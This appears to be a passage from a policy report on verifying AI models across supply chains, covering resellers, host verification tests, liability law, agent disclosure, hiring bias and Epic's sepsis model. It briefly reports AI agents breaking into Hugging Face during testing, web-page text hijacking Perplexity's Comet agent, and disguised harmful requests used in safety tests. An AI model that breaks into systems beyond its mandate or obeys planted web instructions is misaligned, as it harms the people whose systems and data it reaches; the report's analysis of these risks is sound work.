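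Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of questions from US medical licensing exams through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet it passed the fingerprint check at all three. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers may have served the real model with its step-by-step reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

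At two services, the fingerprint of the model offered as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But its score on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official score, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent different requests to different models, and testing from outside can't show which.

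Safety tests run through resellers were unreliable too. With one method of disguising harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Researchers who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it is.

The study left out cloud companies with a documented right to sell a model, such as the host in the bank example. Its failure rate applies instead to customers at the end of a chain with no contract, no disclosed supplier and often no named company to complain to. Testing is most useful to these customers because they have nothing else to rely on. But a service can switch models after the test, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

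### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any host can serve them. When a host does this badly, users tend to blame the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users of its K2 Thinking model often reported strange benchmark scores. Many had used the wrong settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. Moonshot made its own service enforce the correct settings. It then noticed that its service and another company's scored very differently on one benchmark, tested various hosts, and found that such differences were widespread.

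Its first tool, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, concentrated on tool calls. Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to each host and to its own service, and then compared two things:

- **Whether the model called a tool at the right time.** Let P be the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.
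- **Whether the calls were valid.** This is the share of the host's tool calls that had the format the tool required.

The first score can't reach 100% in practice, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot compared its own K2 Thinking service with itself and got an average of only 76%, and it set the pass mark for hosts at 73%. The test can therefore catch a badly configured host, but random variation would hide a rare fault like the bank's.

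With its Kimi K2.6 model, Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six tests.

| Test | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings; it must pass before the other tests start |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Basic faults in handling images, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro, questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
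| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Memory faults and losses from lower precision that appear only in long answers |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench, repairing software | Failures over a whole task with many steps; Moonshot has not released this one |

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. A host could afford this, but it costs much more than the dollar or less a customer would have spent on Gao and colleagues' test.

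Moonshot is an unusual verifier because it does more than test. It gives hosts early access to models so that they can check their systems before customers arrive, and it works with the maintainers of the serving software that hosts share to fix problems. It has also promised to keep a public leaderboard of hosts' results. In July 2026, before the weights of Kimi K3 were released, vLLM (2026), which develops a widely used serving program, announced that it was validating the model with Moonshot and the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD.

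A leaderboard gives hosts a commercial reason to do well. Novita AI, one such host, advertises "96.82% similarity" to Moonshot's service on its marketing page *Comparing Kimi K2 0905 API Providers*. But in November 2025, with the newer K2 Thinking model, Novita scored 72.22% for calling tools at the right time, just under the pass mark.

A host could also try to do well on the test without serving customers any better. Moonshot has published half of its tool-call requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages 2,000 of them so that anyone can run the check. A dishonest host could recognize those requests and treat them specially. Moonshot withholds the other half to make this harder, but customers then have to trust its results on those requests. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard.

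### A fault between the developer and the host

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and applied Moonshot's tool-call test. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM it made 218. The weights were the right ones, and the engineer found three faults in the way the model and the serving software fitted together.

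The most serious problem involved the chat template, a small program that comes with the model and arranges a conversation into the text format the model expects. The text should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM can request this marker through an option, but for security reasons it passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares. Moonshot's template accepted the option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The model then often continued the user's text instead of answering it or calling a tool.

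The next fault occurred when vLLM converted an empty message into a list. The template was written for plain text, so it copied the list's programming symbols into the conversation, which confused the model.

The third fault concerned the labels that identify tool calls. Kimi's labels should follow a particular format, but if earlier labels in a conversation use another format, the model may copy it. When it did, vLLM rejected the whole call. Moonshot's own service never had this problem, because it rewrites all the old labels before passing them to the model. The downloadable weights and template did not include that step.

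Moonshot changed the template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. Valid tool calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer. vLLM had no equivalent, and the two teams began working to add one.

In assume-guarantee terms, the template relied on the serving software to pass on an undeclared option, but nothing guaranteed that it would. Neither side had been careless by its own standards. A test of the weights, or of vLLM with another model, would have found nothing wrong. The engineer found the faults by running the two together and comparing the result with a service that worked. This is strong evidence that such tests are valuable, although they replaced trust in an unchecked combination more than trust in anyone's honesty.

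The hosts that businesses ordinarily use seem to have problems of this kind more often than they cheat. OpenRouter is a company that passes customers' requests on to many hosts. Oliva (2026), writing for the company in *Auto Exacto*, says that differences between hosts are more often caused by the code that reads a model's tool calls than by lower precision, which people blame. OpenRouter depends on good relations with its hosts, so it has a reason to be charitable, but it has compared billions of tool calls, and the vLLM case supports its explanation.

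OpenRouter can be one of the many hands. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that when Epoch used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through OpenRouter, the setting for how much the model should reason didn't reach Amazon's service, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Each company's system could have been working properly on its own while a customer who asked for more reasoning didn't get it.

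### Did the gap between hosts narrow?

If public testing works as its supporters hope, hosts' scores should move closer together over time. Moonshot's published results can't show whether they have. Its November 2025 tables cover two models that it tested on the same day. Earlier rounds measured overall "similarity" to Moonshot's service instead. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lists hosts from 48.93% to 92.87% on that measure, and these scores can't be converted into the newer ones.

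The November tables show that a host can do well on one model and not on another, so a customer can't safely assume that a good result will carry over to the next model. DeepInfra's tool calls were all valid on one version of Kimi K2, but only 86.91% were valid on K2 Thinking. Groq's calls were also all valid on the older version, but it missed that version's pass mark for calling tools at the right time.

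Better evidence on the trend comes from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on August 5, 2025. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis soon compared hosts on a mathematics exam. According to the programmer Simon Willison, at least six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon had 83.3%, Azure 80% and the lowest host 36.7%. In *Provider Variance*, also written for OpenRouter, Clark (2025) compared results from August 11 with results from September and found that the spread had "tightened considerably". He also found little difference between hosts of DeepSeek 3.1, which they had served for longer.

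The gap for that model narrowed within about a month. Public testing may have helped, but hosts were also getting used to the model, and no comparison separates the two explanations.

The gap also seems to reopen with each new model. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models at different hosts and found differences for every one. The hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Some of the differences came from refused or cut-off requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers. Oliva writes that variation peaks when a model launches, which is also when most people want to try it. Kimi K2 needed weeks of repairs after launch, even though Moonshot had prepared changes to the serving software in advance.

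Since March 2026, OpenRouter has re-ranked hosts about every five minutes by speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores, and put the worst performers last, instead of waiting for them to improve. Oliva reports that the error rate for tool calls to two GLM models fell from about 8% to about 1%. Customers got better service without running a test or knowing that a host had failed one. But they now depend on OpenRouter's judgment, and OpenRouter shows hosts its full results before it publishes them. Customers still have to trust a company, though trusting one that can compare many hosts is probably an improvement.

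### Seeds, proofs and secure chips

Stronger methods can detect smaller changes, but most of them need the host's help.

One method removes the randomness from the comparison. Serving software chooses each piece of text using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If the host reveals the seed, someone with the same weights can regenerate the reply and predict nearly every piece. A few will still differ, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, allows for this by measuring how far each piece of the host's text departs from the prediction. It could reliably detect weights stored at four-bit precision from about 300 pieces of text, the length of an ordinary reply.

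The verifier does almost all the extra work in this method. Epoch AI points out that such checks need a correctly configured copy of the model, knowledge of the host's serving software and access to the seed, which not every host offers. A bank can't get a copy of a proprietary model, so the AI lab or an auditor would have to run the replay.

In verifiable computation, the host supplies a mathematical proof that a reply came from a particular set of weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method would suit proprietary models. But the proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

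*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the overhead by auditing only a small random share of requests, and reports that this slows the service by less than 1%. If a host cheats on a fraction f of requests, a customer demands proof for k requests chosen at random, and a proof always exposes cheating, the chance of catching the host is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. For a host that cheats on one request in 20, 90 proofs catch it 99% of the time. Random audits work well against a host that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because it must do so often to save much. They are much less likely to catch a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000.

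The last method uses secure hardware. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded. A customer can check the signature against the chip maker's public key. Hosts could also publish these statements in public logs, as issuers do with website certificates.

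Attestation would have suited the bank better than any statistical test. The cloud company's new serving software would have produced a different statement in July, however small its effect on the replies. The software firm could then have refused to send customers' claims until it had repeated its own test. Attestation also slows the system only modestly. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests.

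Attestation requires the host to buy suitable chips and agree to use them, and the customer to trust the chip maker's design. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys and forge attestations using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The host always has physical access to its own servers, so attestation protects well against accidents and unannounced updates but less well against a determined host.

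### The same as what?

All these methods compare an endpoint with a reference, and a perfect result shows only that they match. A host that faithfully reproduces a dangerous flaw in the developer's model will pass, and a host that happens to correct it may fail.

It isn't always obvious what the reference should be, either. Gao and colleagues used Llama's published weights, while Moonshot uses its own service, which adds the step that rewrites labels and the Enforcer to the weights. A host can run Kimi's weights correctly and still score badly, because the behavior Moonshot advertises comes partly from software it hadn't released. For a proprietary model, the reference is usually the developer's own endpoint, which the developer can change without telling anyone, so a customer's comparison can fail even if the host has changed nothing.

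These tests also don't cover the rest of the product. Suppose the cloud company had never touched its serving software, and the software firm could prove that the model in July was identical to the model in March. The refund tool would still have allowed split payments. The firm's March test results would still have held for the model, but those tests may not have included a customer who kept insisting for an hour.

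## The view that liability will make someone verify

A customer can test an endpoint for less than a dollar, but nobody has to run the test or act on the result. Supporters of liability want to give companies a reason to do both. They argue that if the law makes a failure expensive for whoever could have prevented it, legislators needn't decide in advance who should check what. In their view, companies know their own systems better than regulators do, and each will look for the failures it expects to pay for.

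*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wants to discipline developers through product liability rather than a system of government approvals. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing US law covers AI agents that go rogue.

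### Nissenbaum's case for strict liability

Nissenbaum proposed strict liability in 1996 as an answer to the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated her argument and distinguished accountability from liability. An accountable party steps forward to answer for something it did wrong, while a liable party compensates the victim and may have done nothing wrong. If the law requires fault and nobody can work out who was at fault, the victim bears the loss as bad luck. Strict liability moves that loss to the companies best placed to prevent the harm, which gives them a reason to take extraordinary care.

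Strict liability also removes an incentive that worries Reed and colleagues, which is the incentive for a company not to look at what its AI does. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its AI causes whether it monitors the AI carefully or barely at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must compensate victims overlooks other useful parts of responsibility, such as having to explain what happened. A company that pays promptly may never find out what went wrong, and its other customers may remain exposed to the same fault.

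### A $1 million harm and a $20,000 test

Suppose three companies contribute to a product that has a 4% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. One of them could remove the risk with a test that costs $20,000 a year. The expected harm is $40,000 a year, so the test is worth its price. Whether the company runs it depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Share the company expects to pay | Expected cost without the test | Does it run the test? | Chance of harm above which the test pays |
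|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $40,000 | Yes | 2% |
| A third | $13,333 | No | 6% |
| Nothing | $0 | No | None |

If the harm were certain, even a company that expected to pay a third would run the test, because $20,000 is far less than $333,333. Most failures worth testing for are uncertain, and for these the share matters a lot. The share depends on the legal rule:

- **Strict liability.** A company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. If the whole bill falls on the company that could run the test, it runs the test. If the law divides the bill equally among the three, it doesn't.
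- **Joint and several liability.** The victim can collect the full $1 million from any liable company, which may then reclaim part of it from the others. The company that could run the test ends up paying a third if all three are solvent and share equally, and everything if the other two are bankrupt. It may pay nothing if the victim collects from a company that has given up its right to reclaim.
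- **Fault-based liability.** A company pays only if it was careless. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk of harm, and skipping a $20,000 test that would avoid $40,000 of expected harm looks careless. The company should therefore expect to pay everything if it skips the test and nothing if it runs it. But the victim has to prove who should have run which test. If that seems impossible, the company expects to pay nothing either way.

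In principle, fault-based liability works as well as strict liability when the facts are easy to establish. Nissenbaum preferred strict liability because those facts are hard to establish when many people are involved.

Even with equal shares, the companies could fix the problem among themselves. Together they expect to lose $40,000, so if each contributed $6,667 to the test, all three would be better off. But they can make this bargain only if they know about one another, the risk and the test. A company rarely knows all of this about firms beyond its accountability horizon.

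### The European Union's revised directive

The EU has extended strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, under which it was uncertain what counted as a product. The new directive took effect on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after that deadline, while the old rules still apply to earlier ones. Austria, at least, looks likely to miss the deadline, since *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that its government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

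Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system is a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer must then compensate anyone whom the defect kills, injures or deprives of property or personal data. Several of the rules were clearly written with supply chains in mind:

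- **Components.** If a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of both are liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The component's maker escapes if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions.
- **Updates.** A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arises after it releases a product. This exemption disappears if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
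- **Later modifications.** A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act works similarly. The modifier escapes if it proves that the defect lay in a part it hadn't affected.
- **Open-source software.** Developers who share free software outside any commercial activity are exempt. A company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code.

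Courts must also consider how other products can be expected to affect the one in question. This would help in Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, where retraining system A made system C worse at spotting patients in trouble. An injured patient could claim against C's maker, and a court might well decide that C should have been designed to handle a foreseeable change in A. Although the directive doesn't appoint anyone to verify the connected systems, C's maker now has a financial reason to ask for notice of A's updates and to repeat its own tests.

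The rule on undiscovered defects gives a similar incentive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge then available. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew, so a company can't rely on this exemption if it skipped a test that would have found the defect. Member states may remove the exemption for specific kinds of product.

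### Lost money and rejected applicants

Under the directive, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, and only natural persons can claim for their own damage. The bank therefore couldn't use it to recover its excess refunds. Discussing JPMorgan, which leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that the directive covers harm to people, not money that an agent loses for them. This is a large omission, because companies use many AI products to move money or sort applications.

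The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made some of these claims easier, namely those that depend on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant whom a recruitment system discriminates against.

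The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026).

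### California's bar on blaming the AI

Nissenbaum identified blaming the computer as one of the barriers to accountability. Air Canada tried this in a 2024 Canadian case, arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

California has ruled out one version of this defense. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill, AB 316, in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

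The law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it doesn't make anyone strictly liable. A plaintiff still needs an ordinary legal claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also point to the fault of other people or companies, according to a summary in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. If the bank sued the other companies in California, the cloud company could still blame the software firm's refund tool, and the software firm could blame the cloud company's update.

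### Two lawsuits

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it isn't the employer and doesn't make the hiring decisions. On July 12, 2024, as Blycha and colleagues note, a federal court in California let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

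If courts accept the agency theory, vendors will have a much stronger reason to test their tools for bias. That would be useful because a vendor can compare results across all its customers, whereas each employer sees only its own applicants. A vendor that expected to pay part of the damages might also be more willing to give employers the data they need for audits under New York City's Local Law 144.

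The other case is about testing itself. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety.

The EU's new directive might offer little help to a victim of such a test. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which may protect a developer whose model is still in testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, told Jahangir (2026) that several members of the European Parliament see a legislative gap here. Stanciuc reports that one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants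 a liability act that covers the development and testing of AI as well as finished products.

### Contracts, caps and empty pockets

Software companies have long used contracts to limit their liability. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* describes an implicit "liability wall" around software in the United States. Most tort law, the law of civil wrongs, deals with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care a software developer owes. The essay also warns that exposing software to tort liability could halt the industry's growth.

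Under the EU directive, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and national law can't cap the amount. But companies can still divide the loss among themselves. A small software maker may even agree with the company integrating its component that the integrator won't reclaim anything from it if the component is defective.

Such agreements can undo the incentive to test. Suppose the company that could run the $20,000 test has a contract limiting its share of the loss to $100,000. At a 4% chance of harm, its expected cost is $4,000, so it skips the test. A firm with $200,000 in assets and no insurance would also skip it, since the firm can't lose more than it has. Its expected cost is $8,000, and a harm of $100 million would cost it no more than a harm of $1 million.

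The rest of the loss falls on someone else, perhaps the integrator. If the integrator understands the risk, it can insist on the test before signing the contract, or pay for the test. Otherwise, it will have accepted a loss it can't prevent.

*Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) argues for putting liability on whoever controls the risk, because strict liability for the manufacturer can make the user less careful. The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, but not when a third party contributed. If a hospital ignored a warning about system C, it would be a third party, and C's manufacturer would still owe the patient full compensation if C was defective. The manufacturer could recover from the hospital only if national law allowed it, so the hospital's incentive to check depends on rules outside the directive.

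### Finding the cause

Victims also have to connect the harm to a company. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, emphasizes that it may be impossible to identify which company, or even which combination of companies, caused a particular output. A low chance of proof weakens the incentive to test, just as a cap on liability does. If only one victim in four could prove a claim, a company that would otherwise expect to pay $40,000 would expect to pay $10,000, and wouldn't run a test that cost more than that.

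The EU directive responds to this by letting a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court presumes the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation can count as breaking such a rule, so a company can't protect itself by leaving out the logging.

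A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and needn't explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, probably best with a record of good tests, so the rules make such records valuable to the company that keeps them.

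Joint and several liability also helps, because the victim doesn't have to work out each company's share. The Jotwell review mentions two other approaches. Enterprise liability treats the companies behind a harm as one business. Market-share liability divides the damages by sales when several companies sold the same product and nobody knows whose unit caused the harm. This might suit several hosts that serve the same model, but a developer, a host and an integrator sell different things, so their market shares don't measure how much each contributed to the harm.

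This process begins only after someone notices a harm and complains. In the bank example, the customer who received three refunds of $150 had no reason to complain. The bank was losing its own money, so it had a strong financial incentive to check, but it didn't know that anything had changed. The calculation assumes that the company knows about the 4% risk and the $20,000 test. Liability gives companies a reason to look for such risks, but it doesn't give them access to one another's systems before harm occurs.

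### Insurance, and whether liability changes testing

Insurers could provide some of the missing knowledge, because they see claims from many companies and can require tests before covering one. Insurance also ensures that there is money to pay victims. But premiums have to be lower for companies that test. A company would run the $20,000 test if doing so cut its premium from $40,000 to $5,000. If every company paid $40,000 whether or not it tested, insurance would remove the incentive that liability had created. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could obstruct the use of AI agents if companies can't insure or otherwise manage the exposure. They propose a registry linking each agent to a legally responsible person, partly because they doubt that courts could otherwise trace who should pay.

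The evidence from older products is mixed. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no clear sign that product liability had made them safer. They argue that regulation and the fear of losing customers already gave manufacturers strong reasons to be careful. Those reasons are probably weaker for a company deep in an AI supply chain, because the people affected may never learn its name.

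Liability can also drive suppliers away. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied a surge in US lawsuits against companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the lawsuits had no significant effect on innovation in the materials. A supplier facing liability may therefore refuse risky customers instead of testing more. An AI developer could do the same by forbidding medical uses in its terms of service.

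Neither study measured testing or concerned AI. The EU directive should eventually provide more direct evidence, because member states must publish final appeal judgments under it and the Commission must evaluate it by December 2030, including whether companies can get insurance.

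## Where checks go missing in deployed systems

The five views rest on three explanations of why checks go missing. People who want to make one named party responsible, or to divide duties among suppliers, think nobody has been assigned to check. People who favor auditors or technical tests think those who want to check lack access to the system. Supporters of liability think companies could check but have too little reason to. AI agents, hiring software and hospital prediction tools provide examples of all three, though lack of access explains fewer of them than one might expect.

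### What developers disclose about AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 AI agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, use tools to change things outside the conversation, and handle general tasks without programming by the user. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The index covers 12 chat assistants with tools, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

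Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries across the 30 agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found nothing about third-party testing for 23 agents. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine of the 13 most autonomous agents had no such published evaluation.

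These numbers measure disclosure, and a company that discloses nothing may still have tested its agent thoroughly. The Index distinguishes "none found" from "none", which it reserves for confirmed absence. Still, a business choosing an agent from public information can't tell a careful developer that publishes nothing from a careless one.

Almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Apart from the makers of those models, only Chinese developers run their own. Staufer and colleagues point out that a fault in one model could therefore affect many products, though evaluators have fewer models to examine. But as with the bank's agent, testing the model alone doesn't cover the tools and permissions that a product adds.

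One of the Index's case studies, HubSpot's Breeze, resembles the bank's refund agent. HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships. A business creates an agent by filling in a template on HubSpot's platform, and the model comes from OpenAI. By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot holds several compliance certificates and hired a firm to try to break into the product. The Index found no published methods or results from that test.

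When nobody approves each step, what a particular business's agent does to its records may go unchecked. HubSpot can't anticipate every configuration, and the business can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. This is true, but the business can still test its agent on a copy of its records without seeing inside the model. HubSpot leaves guardrails for a specific agent to the customer, who may assume that a certified product needs no further testing. This testing seems to be missing more because nobody is required to do it than because nobody has the access.

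Comet, a browser agent made by the AI search company Perplexity, is further evidence that access isn't enough. Perplexity makes the browser the agent works in, so it can see the agent in use. The Index found no safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against malicious web pages. In 2025, outside security researchers found that text on a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands. Perplexity may have run tests it didn't publish, but it was well placed to look for this flaw before outsiders did.

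The fullest safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. A company that controls both the model and the product can evaluate them together, which supports the view that one party should be responsible for the whole system. But these companies are also large and closely watched, so public pressure may explain their reporting as much as control over both the model and the product does.

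### What each party in hiring cannot see

A hiring system may combine a program that extracts information from CVs, another that ranks applicants, and a cut-off score chosen by the employer. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review research on such systems, along with the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and New York City's Local Law 144. They describe what each party controls and how much of the system it can see.

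| Party | What it controls | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The algorithm and its updates | How each employer uses the tool, and often the applicants' race or sex |
| Employer | The choice of vendor, the settings and the cut-off score | The training data and the inner workings of the algorithm |
| Regulator | Rules and enforcement | The running system, since it works from documents and complaints |
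| Auditor | Its own independent assessment | Much of the vendor's proprietary system and training data |

Discrimination by the hiring process as a whole goes unchecked. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a CV parser, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off score can each seem unbiased and still discriminate in combination. One reason is that suppliers may use different definitions of fairness, and another is how the components' effects combine numerically.

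Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. The parser passes on all the men but only 900 of the women, perhaps because it mishandles career breaks. The ranking tool then shortlists 50% of the men it receives and 45% of the women, or 500 men and 405 women. The employer's cut-off score selects 20% of those men and 18% of those women for interviews, or 100 men and about 73 women. At each stage the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's, so both vendors and the employer could truthfully report a ratio above the legal rule of thumb of 0.8. The ratio for the whole process is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

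Sharma and Molamohammadi claim that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the combined system. This seems too strong for detecting discrimination. The employer in the example could find the ratio of 0.73 without any knowledge of the algorithms, by counting the men and women who applied and who got interviews. Records of applicants' sex are often incomplete, and job platforms sometimes hold the applicant data and have no obligation to share it. But an employer that wanted the answer could often get a usable estimate by asking applicants directly.

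Access matters much more after the employer has found a disparity. To locate the cause, someone has to test the parser, the ranking tool and the cut-off both separately and together, but vendors protect their methods as trade secrets. Even someone who finds the cause may be unable to fix it, because vendors control their models, the employer controls the cut-off, and the law may not oblige them to coordinate. Contracts also rarely require a vendor to show that a new version is as fair as the old one. If women's interview rates fall, the employer may not know whether the cause is a software update or a change in who applied.

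US discrimination law already makes employers responsible for hiring outcomes, which gives them a kind of duty to count them. Employers still have a reason not to, because a bad result could help rejected applicants sue, which is the incentive not to look that Reed and colleagues describe. Vendors have a similar incentive, since many advertise their products as reducing bias, and Sharma and Molamohammadi report that independent evidence rarely supports such claims. Their study analyzes literature and law, and doesn't measure how often components that each pass their own checks discriminate when combined.

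### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a poor tool for predicting sepsis, even though they had better access to the relevant evidence than employers do. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018 as a model that scores each patient's risk.

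The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues then checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

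Later studies mostly agreed with the lower figure. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined outside studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and got 0.65. Results varied widely by site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the model, so at the worst site it did slightly worse than chance.

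Epic's figures may have been accurate. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher from the 2021 study says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides define the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. As with the reports in the bank example, Epic's result could be accurate and still not show the hospital what it needed to know, which was whether the alarm would identify the right patients in time.

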